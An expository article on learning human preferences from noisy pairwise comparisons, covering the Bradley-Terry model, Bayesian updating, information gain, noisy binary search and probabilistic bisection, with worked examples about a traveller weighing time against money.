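# Learning preferences from noisy comparisons: information theory and indecision

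## How a system learns preferences by asking for comparisons

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that uses people's choices to estimate what they want. In its most common form, a system shows a person two options, such as two draft replies to an email or two ways for a robot arm to move, and asks which is better. This is called a comparison question. The system uses the answers to build a numerical model of the person's preferences, which it can then use to rank options the person has never seen. Designers use this method because they often cannot write down what they want a system to do, but they or the people it serves can recognise it.

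The answers are imperfect because people misread, get tired, change their minds and press the wrong key. A designer can use information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, to work out how much each unreliable answer still reveals and which question to ask next. It is harder to tell how well the result describes the person's values, and that depends on what the learner assumes about where the answers come from.

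### Why comparisons, and where AI systems use them

Comparisons are useful when a goal is hard to state as a rule. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Someone would have to define success as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula tends to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Demonstrations also fail when the robot has many joints and a body unlike ours. So they showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A typical answer took three to five seconds, and about an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, similarly argue that for language models, judging two candidate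 replies is often much easier than writing the ideal one.

Comparisons and ratings each have advantages. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) points out that one evaluator's thumbs-up may mean something different from another's, whereas "this one rather than that one" is unambiguous. Ratings also separate items of similar quality poorly. But they can be cheaper and easier to give, and a few of them quickly show roughly where an item stands, while a comparison between the two worst candidates gives almost no information about which candidate is best. The paper's method combines the two, using mostly ratings early and mostly comparisons late.

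Each comparison also gives little information, at most one bit, which is the amount in the toss of a fair coin. Zhou and Biyik (2026) note in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that learning a reward model can take thousands of comparisons. A hundred options make 4,950 possible pairs, and much of the theory is about how to avoid asking about most of them.

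Developers of language models mainly use comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people prefer. In the standard arrangement, described in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), an annotator sees a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one. Developers fit the reward model to these marks and then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a project on explanations that help people make accurate judgements, researchers collected 18,891 comparisons from 1,819 people, about ten each. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) instead uses a publicly available reward model and involves no new human labels. Where a program can check whether an output is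 correct, developers may not need comparisons at all. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training without them, to avoid the noise a reward model would introduce. Comparisons are still needed for qualities such as tone, tact and helpfulness, which no program can check.

Robotics uses the same kind of question on a smaller scale. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot arm carry coffee past a laptop and a person. The robot learned how much distance to keep from each through choices between two movements. Recommendation is the third large use. Stanford's *Action*, a chapter of an online textbook, observes that a video service usually cannot measure how rewarding someone found a video but can see which one they picked. Conversational recommendation systems ask the user to choose directly because, according to *When and How to Ask* (2026), people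 often find it difficult to put their preferences into words.

### Utility, weights and the Bradley-Terry model

To learn anything general from a choice, the system needs a description of the options, usually a list of numerical features. For the coffee-carrying robot, Merker and colleagues used four that matter to the task: distance from the laptop, distance from the person, height above the table and how upright the cup stays. In a language model, the features are numbers that the network computes for itself, and there are many more (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, according to Liu and colleagues).

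The simplest theory of preference then gives every feature a weight, which says how much the feature counts, and adds up the results:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

The sum u(x) is the utility of option x, a number expressing how good the option is for the person. An option's features are the same for everyone, so only the weights differ from person to person, and researchers treat them as a formal representation of the person's values.

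A traveller is choosing between a train and a bus. Each option has two features, the hours it saves and the money it saves (in units of €10), compared with the slowest and most expensive way of making the trip. The train saves three hours and €10, so its features are (3, 1). The bus saves one hour and €30, so its features are (1, 3). If the traveller's weights are 0.8 for time and 0.2 for money, the train has utility 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, and the bus has utility 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

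If people always picked the option with higher utility, this traveller would take the train every time. Real choices are less regular, and the standard way to allow for that is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(choose x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

Here β is the choice consistency, which sets how closely choices follow utility. With β = 1 and a utility difference of 1.2, the chance of choosing the train is 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 0.77. With β = 3 it would be 0.97, and with β = 0 every choice would be a coin toss. Only the difference between the utilities enters the formula, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. The model also predicts that people will often choose the worse option when the two are nearly as good as each other, and rarely when one is far better.

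### Learning from one answer

The learner must work backwards from the traveller's choice to infer the weights. Suppose it considers only two candidate sets of weights, (0.8, 0.2) for a time-minded traveller, as above, and (0.2, 0.8) for a thrifty one. For the thrifty traveller, the utilities are swapped, at 1.4 for the train and 2.6 for the bus. Before asking any question, the learner gives each candidate a probability of one half. β is known or assumed to be 1. The traveller chooses the train.

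After each answer, the learner applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that a traveller with those preferences would have given that answer, then rescales the products so that they add up to one.

| Candidate | Before | Chance of choosing the train | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-minded (0.8, 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.385 | 0.77 |
| Thrifty (0.2, 0.8) | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.115 | 0.23 |

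The last column is the posterior, the learner's probabilities over possible weights after the answer. If the learner repeats the question and the traveller, answering independently, picks the train again, the probability of the time-minded candidate rises to 0.92. If the traveller picks the bus instead, both candidates return to one half. No finite number of answers can rule out the thrifty candidate, because a thrifty traveller sometimes takes the train.

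Real systems do the same with far more candidates, typically hundreds or thousands of weight vectors sampled from the posterior. Even sampling is hard for neural networks because they have so many parameters, so Zhou and Biyik confine the uncertainty to a small set of directions in which the network can vary.

The starting probabilities, called the prior, also need more thought than an even split, because they decide most of the outcome when there are few answers. Recent work puts much of its effort into choosing them. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) ask a language model how much a given user would probably pay for, say, an hour less travel, and turn the reply into a prior. Across seven sets of choice data, predictions made before observing any choices were 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate with this prior than with an uninformative one. Merker and colleagues build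 the prior from the person's earlier demonstrations to the robot. They use what the demonstrations show about features the person attended to, and assume no knowledge of the person's preferences about features they neglected.

### Entropy and information gain

How much did the traveller's answer tell the learner? The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy. For candidates with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

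H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and its unit is the bit. Two equally likely candidates have an entropy of 1 bit. When the learner is certain, entropy is zero. After the choice of the train the probabilities are 0.77 and 0.23, which gives an entropy of 0.78 bits. The answer therefore removed 0.22 bits of uncertainty. An infallible traveller would have removed the whole bit.

To plan its questions, a learner has to evaluate each one before getting the answer. It uses the information gain, which is the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior, also called the mutual information between the answer and the weights. For the first question the gain is 0.22 bits, because either answer, train or bus, would lower the entropy from 1 bit to 0.78. Asking the same question again has a smaller expected gain. The probability of "train" is now 0.64, and that answer would lower the entropy to 0.41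 bits. The probability of "bus" is 0.36, and that answer would raise the entropy back to 1. The average is 0.62, so the expected gain is 0.78 − 0.62 = 0.16 bits. A single answer can increase the learner's uncertainty, but if the model is right, a question never increases it on average.

There is a second way to write the same quantity, and it is the more useful one in practice:

information gain = H(answer) − average over candidates of H(answer, if that candidate is right)

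For the first question this is 1 − 0.78 = 0.22, as before. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) bases its method on this form because the entropy of a yes-or-no answer is easy to compute, while the entropy of a distribution over thousands of weights is hard to compute. The form also shows that a good question is one where each candidate makes a confident prediction but the candidates disagree, so the learner is unsure what the person will answer.

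A question is useless if its answer can't help distinguish between the two candidates. For example, the traveller might be offered one connection that saves three hours and €30 and another that saves one hour and €10. Both candidates choose the better connection with probability 0.88, so the information gain is zero. The gain is also zero if the traveller is offered the same train twice, even though the answer is then as unpredictable as possible, with a full bit of entropy. A learner that looked only for unpredictable answers would ask questions like the second one. Houlsby and colleagues tested a rule of that kind on artificial data with a patch of pure noise in it, and it performed poorly.

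Work on reward models often advises asking about near-ties, pairs whose rewards are almost equal, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from this intuition. The advice is sound when the two options differ a lot and the learner's best guess balances the differences, as with the train and the bus, but bad when the options are near-copies. The statistical formula that Liu and colleagues give for the value of a comparison includes both the uncertainty of the outcome, which should be high, and the contrast in features, which should be large.

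### Choosing each question in the light of the last

A fixed questionnaire puts the same questions to everyone, while active learning chooses each question based on the answers so far. The time-minded traveller's weights imply that an hour is worth €40, and the thrifty traveller's imply that it is worth €2.50. Suppose another traveller values an hour at €21.50 and answers without mistakes, and the learner knows only that the value lies between €0 and €64. The learner first asks whether the traveller would pay €32 to arrive an hour earlier. The traveller says no, so the learner asks about €16, and the traveller says yes. The learner then asks about €24 (no), €20 (yes), €22 (no) and €21 (yes), so after six questions it has placed the value between €21 and €22. Six fixed amounts spread evenly over the scale would have narrowed the value only to a range of about €9, and a fixed list would need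 63 amounts to guarantee a range of €1.

Each answer here halves the range, so it provides one full bit of information, and six answers identify one of 64 intervals. The textbook belongs to Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, which teaches the same search as a way to find how, for example, a doctor would trade off missed diagnoses against false alarms.

Plain halving cannot recover from a mistaken answer. If the traveller had said yes to €32 by accident, it would have ruled out every value below €32, and five correct answers later it would have narrowed the range to between €32 and €33. A Bayesian learner only lowers the probability of the rejected half, so it can return to that half if later answers fit the other one poorly.

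The idea is older than its use in AI. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) applied Shannon's measure to the design of experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (MacKay, 1992) used expected informativeness to select data for machine learning. Houlsby and colleagues then extended their own version to preferences by treating "is x better than y?" as a classification problem about the pair. Their method clearly outperformed random questions and, averaged over the classification datasets they tried, needed fewer labels than any other method they compared it with.

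Later results are more mixed. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026), an AI assistant could ask five questions to find out how a user likes things explained. Most of the benefit came from knowing which preferences tend to occur together across a population (people who want detail often want worked examples too). Choosing the questions adaptively saved about one more question per conversation. Christiano and colleagues used a cruder rule, asking about the pairs on which several reward models' predictions differed most, which made the results worse in some tasks.

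MacKay had already identified a likely weakness in all such criteria, which is that they assume the truth is among the learner's candidates. If our traveller avoids buses because of travel sickness, no weighting of time and money is right, and the learner will use its questions to decide between two wrong descriptions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) raises the same concern about moral judgements, where assuming the wrong form for a person's preferences can undermine the method.

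A further assumption is that people already have a preference for the learner to find, and much of the evidence for active learning cannot test it. Houlsby and colleagues converted ordinary numerical datasets into comparisons, so no person answered them. Bose and colleagues simulated their users. Merker and colleagues did run a study with people, but in their simulations the answers came from a fixed set of true weights. A simulated user of this kind always has a preference to find. The Bradley-Terry model assumes the same of everyone, treating any answer that goes against a person's existing utilities as noise.

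A person may have no preference between two options. The traveller may find the train and the bus equally good, or may care a great deal about both time and money but never have settled how to trade one against the other. When asked to choose, they will still press a button. If they choose the train, the learner will raise the probability of the time-minded candidate to 0.77 and record a gain of 0.22 bits, just as it would for a traveller with a clear preference.

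## The answer as a message through a noisy channel

When the traveller presses the button for the train, the learner receives a message that may be wrong. Information theory sets exact limits on how much such messages can reveal. The signal is the person's true answer, which is the option with the higher utility under their weights. The reply is the message the learner receives and has to decode. The channel is the rule that gives the probability of each reply for each true answer.

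The analogy is close, with two differences. The designer of a telephone line can add redundancy to the signal so that the receiver can correct errors, but a person answering questions adds none, so any protection has to come from the learner's choice of questions. Communication theory also starts from a message that somebody has already selected. For preferences, this means assuming that a true answer exists before the learner asks, and all the theorems in this tradition depend on that assumption.

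### Twenty questions with lies

The oldest version of the problem is a parlour game. Bob thinks of a whole number between 1 and n, and Alice tries to find it with yes-or-no questions. If Bob is truthful, Alice can halve the range each time and needs log₂ n questions, which is 10 for 1,024 numbers. Alfréd Rényi asked in 1961 what happens when some answers are wrong. Stanisław Ulam independently came up with the same puzzle and published it in 1976, with a million objects and one permitted lie. *The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) sorts the many later versions of this Rényi-Ulam game by how they restrict Bob's lies.

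In Ulam's version, Bob may lie up to k times and can choose the worst moments to do it. Alice then needs roughly log₂ n + k log₂ log₂ n questions. The second term is there because once Alice is certain of the number, she also knows which answers were lies, and the answers must have supplied that information too. With 1,024 numbers and at most one lie, q questions leave q + 1 possibilities for the lie (any one of the answers, or none). Alice therefore has to tell apart 1,024 × (q + 1) cases, and q yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^q cases. The smallest q that is large enough is 14, so allowing one lie adds at least four questions to the ten she would need if Bob never lied.

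Bob is harder to beat if he may lie in a fixed share of his answers. As Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Kempe and Singhal (2017) recount in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs*, Alice cannot be sure of winning once that share reaches one third. Much of the difficulty comes from Bob's freedom to save his lies for later. Dagan and colleagues report that Alice can succeed against any share below one half if the limit applies at every point in the game and not only at the end.

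In Rényi's version, each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Alice can cope with any p below one half, though she can never be completely certain. Preference learning usually adopts this model, because few people try to deceive a system about what an hour is worth to them, and nobody knows beforehand how many mistakes a session will contain. But its guarantees hold only if the errors are independent. In the adversarial model, a guarantee against k lies covers any pattern of k errors, including k errors caused by a single misunderstanding.

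### The flipping channel and its capacity

Under Rényi's error model, the true answer arrives unchanged with probability 1 − p and reversed with probability p. Engineers call this a binary symmetric channel.

To see how much it can carry, suppose first that the learner already knows the true answer. The reply is still uncertain, like the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability p, and the entropy of that coin is

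h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This uncertainty is pure noise, and it is the same for both true answers. Now suppose that the learner does not know the true answer and gives "yes" a probability of u. It will hear "yes" with probability r = u(1 − p) + (1 − u)p. The information gain is the entropy of the reply minus the part that is noise:

information gain about the true answer = h(r) − h(p)

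The entropy h(r) is largest, at one bit, when r is one half, and that happens when u is one half. The most that a reply can convey is therefore

C = 1 − h(p)

which is the capacity of the channel in bits per question. The 0.22 bits that the learner gained from its first question about the train is the capacity of a flipping channel with p = 0.23.

An error rate of one in ten gives h(0.1) = 0.469, so each reply carries at most 0.531 bits. Almost half the information is lost because the learner does not know which replies are wrong. *Twenty Questions with Noise* (Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman, 2012) lists for comparison a channel that loses one reply in ten and marks the gap. That channel carries 0.9 bits, which is one reason to consider allowing a third answer. The flipping channel carries nothing at p = 0.5, but at p = 1 it carries a full bit again, because a learner that knows the person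 always gives the opposite answer can reverse each reply.

Rényi showed that the number of random-error questions needed to find one of n equally likely options is about log₂ n divided by the capacity. For 1,024 options:

| Error rate p | h(p) | Capacity, bits | Questions at the capacity limit | Average number sufficient for 95% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 19 | 33 |
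| 0.25 | 0.811 | 0.189 | 53 | 84 |
| 0.4 | 0.971 | 0.029 | 344 | 513 |

The capacity limit describes long searches, in which the questions needed to become sure at the end are few compared with the rest. The last column includes those final questions. It uses a bound that Marat Burnashev and Kamil Zigangirov proved in 1974 and that Gretta and Price restate in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023). If the learner may be wrong with probability δ, an average of (log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − p)/p)) / C questions is enough.

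Clever questioning cannot beat the leading term by much. Gretta and Price prove a matching lower limit, except that a learner allowed to fail 5% of the time can save nearly 5% of its questions on average by occasionally guessing without asking anything. The proofs are delicate, and Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021) found two gaps in a well-known 2008 analysis in *Noisy searching*. In one, the earlier proof selected the questions that fell on one side of the target and treated their replies as independent coin tosses. The errors are independent, but earlier replies determine where later questions fall, so the selected replies may not be independent. The repaired proofs leave the leading term, log₂ n divided by the capacity, unchanged.

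### Probabilistic bisection

In 1963, Michael Horstein described a method that approaches the limit. A sender transmits a number over a channel that sometimes flips bits, and can see which bits arrived. At each step, the sender signals whether the number is above or below the median of the receiver's posterior, the point with half the probability on each side. In a questionnaire, the sender has less to do because the learner finds the median and puts it into the question.

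Suppose again that an hour is worth €21.50 to the traveller, and the learner knows only that the value lies between €0 and €64. It starts with equal probability everywhere and then repeats three steps:

1. Find the median of the posterior and ask whether the traveller would pay that much to arrive an hour earlier.
2. Multiply the probability of every value on the side that the reply indicates by 2(1 − p).
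3. Multiply the probability of every value on the other side by 2p.

These factors come from Bayes' rule. The reply has probability 1 − p if the true value is on the indicated side and p if it is on the other. For a question asked at the median, the overall probability of the reply is one half, and dividing by it doubles both.

With p = 0.1, the factors are 1.8 and 0.2. After the mistaken "yes" to €32 that defeated plain halving, bisection goes as follows:

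| Amount asked about | Reply | Probability that the value is below €32 |
|---|---|---|
| €32.00 | yes (a mistake) | 0.10 |
| €46.22 | no | 0.18 |
| €38.32 | no | 0.32 |
| €33.93 | no | 0.58 |
| €27.43 | no | 0.92 |
| €15.24 | yes | 0.85 |

After three correct replies, the median is back on the correct side of €32. After six replies, one of them wrong, the learner assigns a probability of 0.72 to the range between €15.24 and €27.43. It didn't need to identify the mistake or ask about €32 again. A run of "no" is unlikely if the first "yes" was right, so the later replies are evidence that it was wrong.

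Real questionnaires often have a limited set of possible questions, and the median may fall between two of them. Burnashev and Zigangirov's version divides the range into equal intervals and chooses at random between questions close to the median. *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping* (2019) describes how the odds are set so that the average question is at the median. According to *Extrinsic Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2013), Horstein proposed his scheme to reach capacity, and Burnashev and Zigangirov proved that theirs reaches it.

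Bisection is greedy, meaning that it always asks the question with the largest immediate information gain. Greedy strategies are usually only rules of thumb, since a less informative question now might allow better ones later. But Jedynak and colleagues proved that planning ahead does no better in this problem. In their setup, the learner can choose any set of values and ask whether the target lies in it, and the true answer passes through a fixed channel. The expected fall in entropy then depends only on the set's posterior probability. For the flipping channel, the expected fall is largest when this probability is one half, where it equals C.

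The proof works backwards from the last question. With one question left, the learner can gain at most C on average. With two left, it can still gain C from the last one whatever the current question and answer are, because some set always has a posterior probability of one half. Gaining C now therefore does not reduce what it can gain later. By the same reasoning, the lowest expected entropy after N questions is the present entropy minus N × C. At p = 0.1, each question shrinks the effective range of possible values to about 69% of its former length at best, compared with 50% for a traveller who never makes mistakes.

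These figures are averages, and individual replies change the entropy by different amounts. In the example, the "no" to €46.22 lowered it by 0.28 bits, while a "yes" would have lowered it by 0.79. Entropy does not measure distance from the truth, but Rolf Waeber and colleagues later proved, as Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues report, that the expected distance between the bisection estimate and the target also falls, and does so exponentially with the number of questions.

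With two unknown quantities, the connection is weaker. Jedynak and colleagues point out that the joint entropy can become arbitrarily low while one of the two quantities remains as uncertain as before. A learner could estimate the weight on time to many decimal places, learn nothing about the weight on comfort, and still reach a very low joint entropy.

They also found an equally good policy that chooses its questions without using the replies. It amounts to asking for the binary digits of the target. The first question is whether the value lies between €0 and €32, the second is whether it lies either between €0 and €16 or between €32 and €48, and so on. The earlier finding that a fixed list would need 63 amounts still holds, because that list contained only questions of the form "would you pay this much?". Such a question splits the posterior in half only at the median, and the learner has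 to see the replies to know where the median is. The digit questions avoid this problem, but hardly anyone could answer them sensibly.

### From the true answer to the weights

Bisection looks for one number, while a person's values involve several weights, and a single comparison only says on which side of a dividing line those weights fall. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, show when this makes no difference to the count of bits. Write θ for the weights, Z for the true answer to a given question and Y for the reply. They assume three things about the noise:

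- The weights and the question together settle the true answer. Z is the option with the highest utility, and a fixed rule breaks ties, so chance plays no part in the preference itself.
- Once the true answer is given, the reply depends on nothing further about the weights and on none of the earlier replies. Two travellers who both prefer the train will choose it equally often, even if one prefers it strongly and the other only just.
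- Different true answers give the replies different probabilities. At p = 0.5 this fails, and the learner can find out nothing.

The channel also stays the same from one question to the next. Under these conditions, a reply gives exactly as much information about the weights as about the true answer.

The proof is short. Write H(θ | Y) for the uncertainty about the weights that remains, on average, once the reply is known, and similarly for the other quantities. Given the reply, the weights and the true answer share a certain amount of information, and this amount is the same whichever of the two one starts from:

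H(θ | Y) − H(θ | Y, Z) = H(Z | Y) − H(Z | Y, θ)

The last term is zero, because the weights settle the true answer. The term H(θ | Y, Z) equals H(θ | Z), because someone who knows the true answer learns nothing more about the weights from the reply. This leaves

H(θ | Y) = H(θ | Z) + H(Z | Y)

After a noisy reply, then, the uncertainty about the weights is what a perfectly reliable answer would have left, plus the remaining doubt about what the true answer was. A perfectly reliable answer would have removed H(Z) bits, so H(θ | Z) = H(θ) − H(Z). Substituting this gives

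H(θ) − H(θ | Y) = H(Z) − H(Z | Y)

The left side is the information gain about the weights, and the right side is the gain about the true answer. If the posterior is evenly split over a question, a reliable answer would remove one bit of uncertainty about the weights. With p = 0.1, the noisy reply leaves 0.469 bits of doubt about the true answer, so it removes 0.531 bits.

This makes questions easy to compare. For each one, the learner only has to find the share u of the posterior that favours the first option and compute h(r) − h(p) from it.

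The result also extends the case for greedy questioning from one number to many. No strategy can get more than K × C bits from K questions. If a greedy learner can always find a question that splits the posterior in the best proportion, it reaches that limit and is therefore optimal over any number of questions. For two options and the flipping channel, the best proportion is half and half.

A question that splits the posterior evenly always exists if the designer is free to invent options. A comparison depends on the difference between the two options' lists of features, and this difference has a direction. Suppose that 70% of the posterior favours the first option. Reversing the direction swaps the options, so only 30% then favours the first. If the designer turns the direction gradually from the original to its reverse, the share changes without jumps, provided the posterior is spread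 smoothly over the weights, so it must pass through 50%.

A real catalogue of trains or films may contain no pair that achieves the ideal split. Pallone and colleagues show that the information lost is then roughly proportional to the square of the distance from that split, so a split close to the ideal loses little. At p = 0.1, a 60–40 split yields 0.51 bits, while a 90–10 split yields 0.21. But when the ideal split is unavailable, the theorem no longer guarantees that the greedy strategy is optimal, and a learner that plans ahead might do better.

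The result requires errors to depend only on the true answer. *Near-Optimal Target Learning With Stochastic Binary Signals* describes this assumption as typical of the literature on noisy search, where a channel with a constant error rate corrupts the correct answer. The Bradley-Terry model violates the assumption because its errors become more frequent as the options get closer. The assumption would also fail if thrifty travellers read fares more carefully than time-minded ones. The frequency of errors would then be evidence about the weights, and H(θ | Y, Z) would no longer equal H(θ | Z).

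Pallone and colleagues defend their version of the flipping channel partly as a description of indecision. They suggest that a user without a strong opinion may pick one of the options at random. In their formula, the person gives the true answer with probability α and otherwise chooses at random. With two options, half of the random choices are right by luck, so p = (1 − α)/2. An error rate of 0.1 therefore describes a person who slips on a tenth of the questions and a person who picks at random on a fifth of them equally well. Their replies have the same probabilities, so the learner gains the same 0.531 bits from a reply by either person.

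This is a thin account of indecision. It attributes random choices to the lack of a strong opinion, yet makes them equally likely on every question, however easy or hard. It also assumes that the undecided person has a true answer. The tie-breaking rule supplies one even when the utilities are equal, and the smooth distribution over weights gives exact ties between different options a probability of zero. The theorem measures information about this assumed answer, so it cannot show that a person who hesitates between the train and the bus has one. The paper's experiments cannot show this either, because they used simulated users choosing among 13,108 physics papers.

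### Why asking again is a poor remedy

Asking every question several times and taking the majority answer works if the errors are independent, but it wastes questions. Suppose p = 0.1 and the learner has just asked a question that split the posterior in half, so it now gives the indicated answer a probability of 0.9. Asking the same question again would yield 0.21 bits, while a new question at the new median would yield 0.53 bits. If the second reply agrees with the first, asking a third time would add only 0.03 bits.

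To find one of 1,024 options, a learner could use ordinary halving and ask each of the ten questions seven times. That takes 70 replies, and the majority reply is correct on all ten questions with probability 0.97. If the learner moves on as soon as four replies to a question agree, the average number of replies falls to about 44. Probabilistic bisection needs at most about 35 on average for the same reliability.

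The gap widens with the size of the problem. A longer search has more steps at which the majority answer can be wrong, so each step needs more repetitions to keep the overall risk of error constant. Nowak (2009) calculates in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* that this multiplies the number of questions by an extra logarithmic factor, and conjectures that no scheme based on repetition can avoid it. Dagan and colleagues note that when the answerer may lie up to k times, asking every question 2k + 1 times multiplies the total by a factor on the order of k, while the best methods add only a small number of questions for each lie.

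In simulations with a billion possible positions, Gretta and Price found that repetition used 2.3 times as many queries as their own method, which does Bayesian updates most of the time. Two earlier algorithms had removed the extra factor in theory, but they did worse than repetition in the same simulations. Gretta and Price estimate that the better of the two would overtake repetition only at sizes too large for any practical use.

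A bigger problem than waste is that the calculations all assume that a person who answers a question twice makes an error the second time with the same probability p, regardless of what happened the first time. Jedynak and colleagues define the channel as having no memory, and Nowak states that each repetition is an independent draw. But people can remember their earlier answers, and many of their mistakes have lasting causes.

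Suppose the traveller always takes "€32 to arrive an hour earlier" to mean a fare of €32 for the whole trip. The learner asks three times and gets "yes" three times. If it treats the replies as independent, its probability that the value is above €32 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, then to 0.988 and then to 0.999. But the second and third replies repeat the first and add no information, so the probability should still be 0.9. One time in ten, this learner will be almost certain of something false. A majority vote doesn't help, because when the first reply is wrong, the other two are wrong as well.

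Asking different questions gives some protection against wrong answers. Mark Braverman and Elchanan Mossel studied a learner that has one noisy answer for each pair of items in a list and must find the most likely ranking, a setting that Dagan and colleagues include in their survey. The learner cannot correct a wrong answer about one pair by asking again, but comparisons of those two items with the others can outweigh it. Questions about other amounts corrected the search in the same way after the mistaken "yes" to €32.

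For this to work, mistakes on different questions must be independent, but a single misunderstanding can affect many answers. A traveller who always forgets that the bus charges for luggage will lean towards the bus in every comparison that includes a bus. More comparisons of the same kind will only strengthen the inference that the traveller likes buses. Such a consistent mistake cannot be distinguished from a real preference using the replies alone.

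If the target is a fact about the world, the learner can question other people too. *On Decentralized Estimation with Active Queries* (Tsiligkaridis, Sadler and Hero, 2013) explains that when several people with independent errors answer questions about the same target, each round can yield information equal to the sum of their channels' capacities. This is seldom possible with preferences, because a second traveller's replies are messages about that traveller's own weights.

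Repeating a question can also mislead the learner about someone who is undecided. A traveller who cannot choose between the train and the bus may pick the train on a whim, remember the choice and give the same answer whenever the question returns. The learner then infers a reliable preference for the train from the perfectly consistent answers, but the later answers show only that the traveller remembers the first one.

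## When the noise depends on the question

The flipping channel has the same error rate for every question, but under the Bradley-Terry model errors become more common as the options get closer in utility. With β = 1, a person picks the worse option 5% of the time when the utilities differ by 3 and 45% of the time when they differ by 0.2. Each question therefore has its own channel, so a learner that chooses the question also chooses how noisy the reply will be.

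When the error rate is constant, the learner can rank questions by how evenly they split the posterior. This no longer works when errors depend on the utility difference, because two questions with the same split can then differ a hundredfold in how much information their answers provide.

### Two reasons a reply is hard to predict

A learner may expect "train" and "bus" with equal probability either because it does not know the traveller's weights or because it knows them well and们 they imply that the traveller would waver. In the first case, some of the learner's candidate weights would almost certainly lead to the train and others to the bus, so a reply helps to identify the right ones. In the second case, the choice between the two options is random, and a reply gives no information about weights the learner already knows.

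Information gain keeps the two apart. The formula that Houlsby and colleagues used can be read as

information gain = uncertainty about the reply − average wavering

The wavering is the entropy the reply would still have if the learner knew the weights. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) describe the two terms as the robot's uncertainty and the human's.

Take two equally likely hypotheses about the traveller. Under one, the first option is better by d, and under the other it is worse by d. The time-minded and thrifty travellers fit this pattern for any choice between some hours and the same number of €10 notes. The train and the bus differ by two hours and €20, which gives d = 1.2. Changing the amounts changes d:

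| Choice | d | Uncertainty about the reply (bits) | Wavering (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes or €3.33 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 2 hours or €20 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 5 hours or €50 | 3 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

The learner considers both possible replies to each question equally likely, and all three questions trade time for money at €10 an hour. Yet the reply to the five-hour question gives roughly a hundred times as much information as the reply to the 20-minute question. Both kinds of traveller care little about 20 minutes or €3.33, so their choices on that question hardly differ.

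The learner calculates the wavering from the utilities and β instead of observing it. The resulting term predicts how often a person with given weights would choose each option, but not why. It is the same for a traveller who finds the options equally good, one who is torn between them and one who reads carelessly, so "the human's uncertainty" is a generous name for it.

### A rule that asks about identical options

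A popular rule in robotics, called volume removal, does not account for the wavering. It scores a question by the average share of the total probability that the reply removes before the learner rescales the rest. For example, the traveller's choice of the train removed half.

If the learner expects the first option with probability r, that reply removes 1 − r of the total, and the other reply removes r. The expected removal is r(1 − r) + (1 − r)r = 2r(1 − r), which is largest at r = ½. Two identical options always give r = ½, since nobody has a reason to prefer either. Bıyık and colleagues used a similar argument to prove that no question scores higher than a choice between identical options, even though the learner can learn nothing from it. For questions with two options, 2r(1 − r) also increases with the entropy of the reply, so the rule ranks questions in the same order as the uncertainty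 term alone.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the optimisation. The search for the best question has many local peaks, and the software usually stopped at one where the question was at least somewhat useful.

Even when two options differ, they can be too similar for a person to tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a robot learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate. At first, every speed from 0 to 10 m/s is equally likely to be the favourite, so the robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s. A correct answer would rule out half the range, but hardly anyone could see the difference. If people prefer whichever speed is closer to their favourite, a choice between 3 and 7 m/s would also split the range at 5 m/s, and most people could answer it.

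Information gain recovered the weights faster than volume removal in simulations of four tasks, including driving a car and tossing objects into baskets. The simulations used 100 randomly drawn sets of weights for each task. Simulated users also made fewer mistakes with information gain, especially in the early questions. Allowing the reply "about equal" improved volume removal, because identical options no longer had the top score, but information gain still did better.

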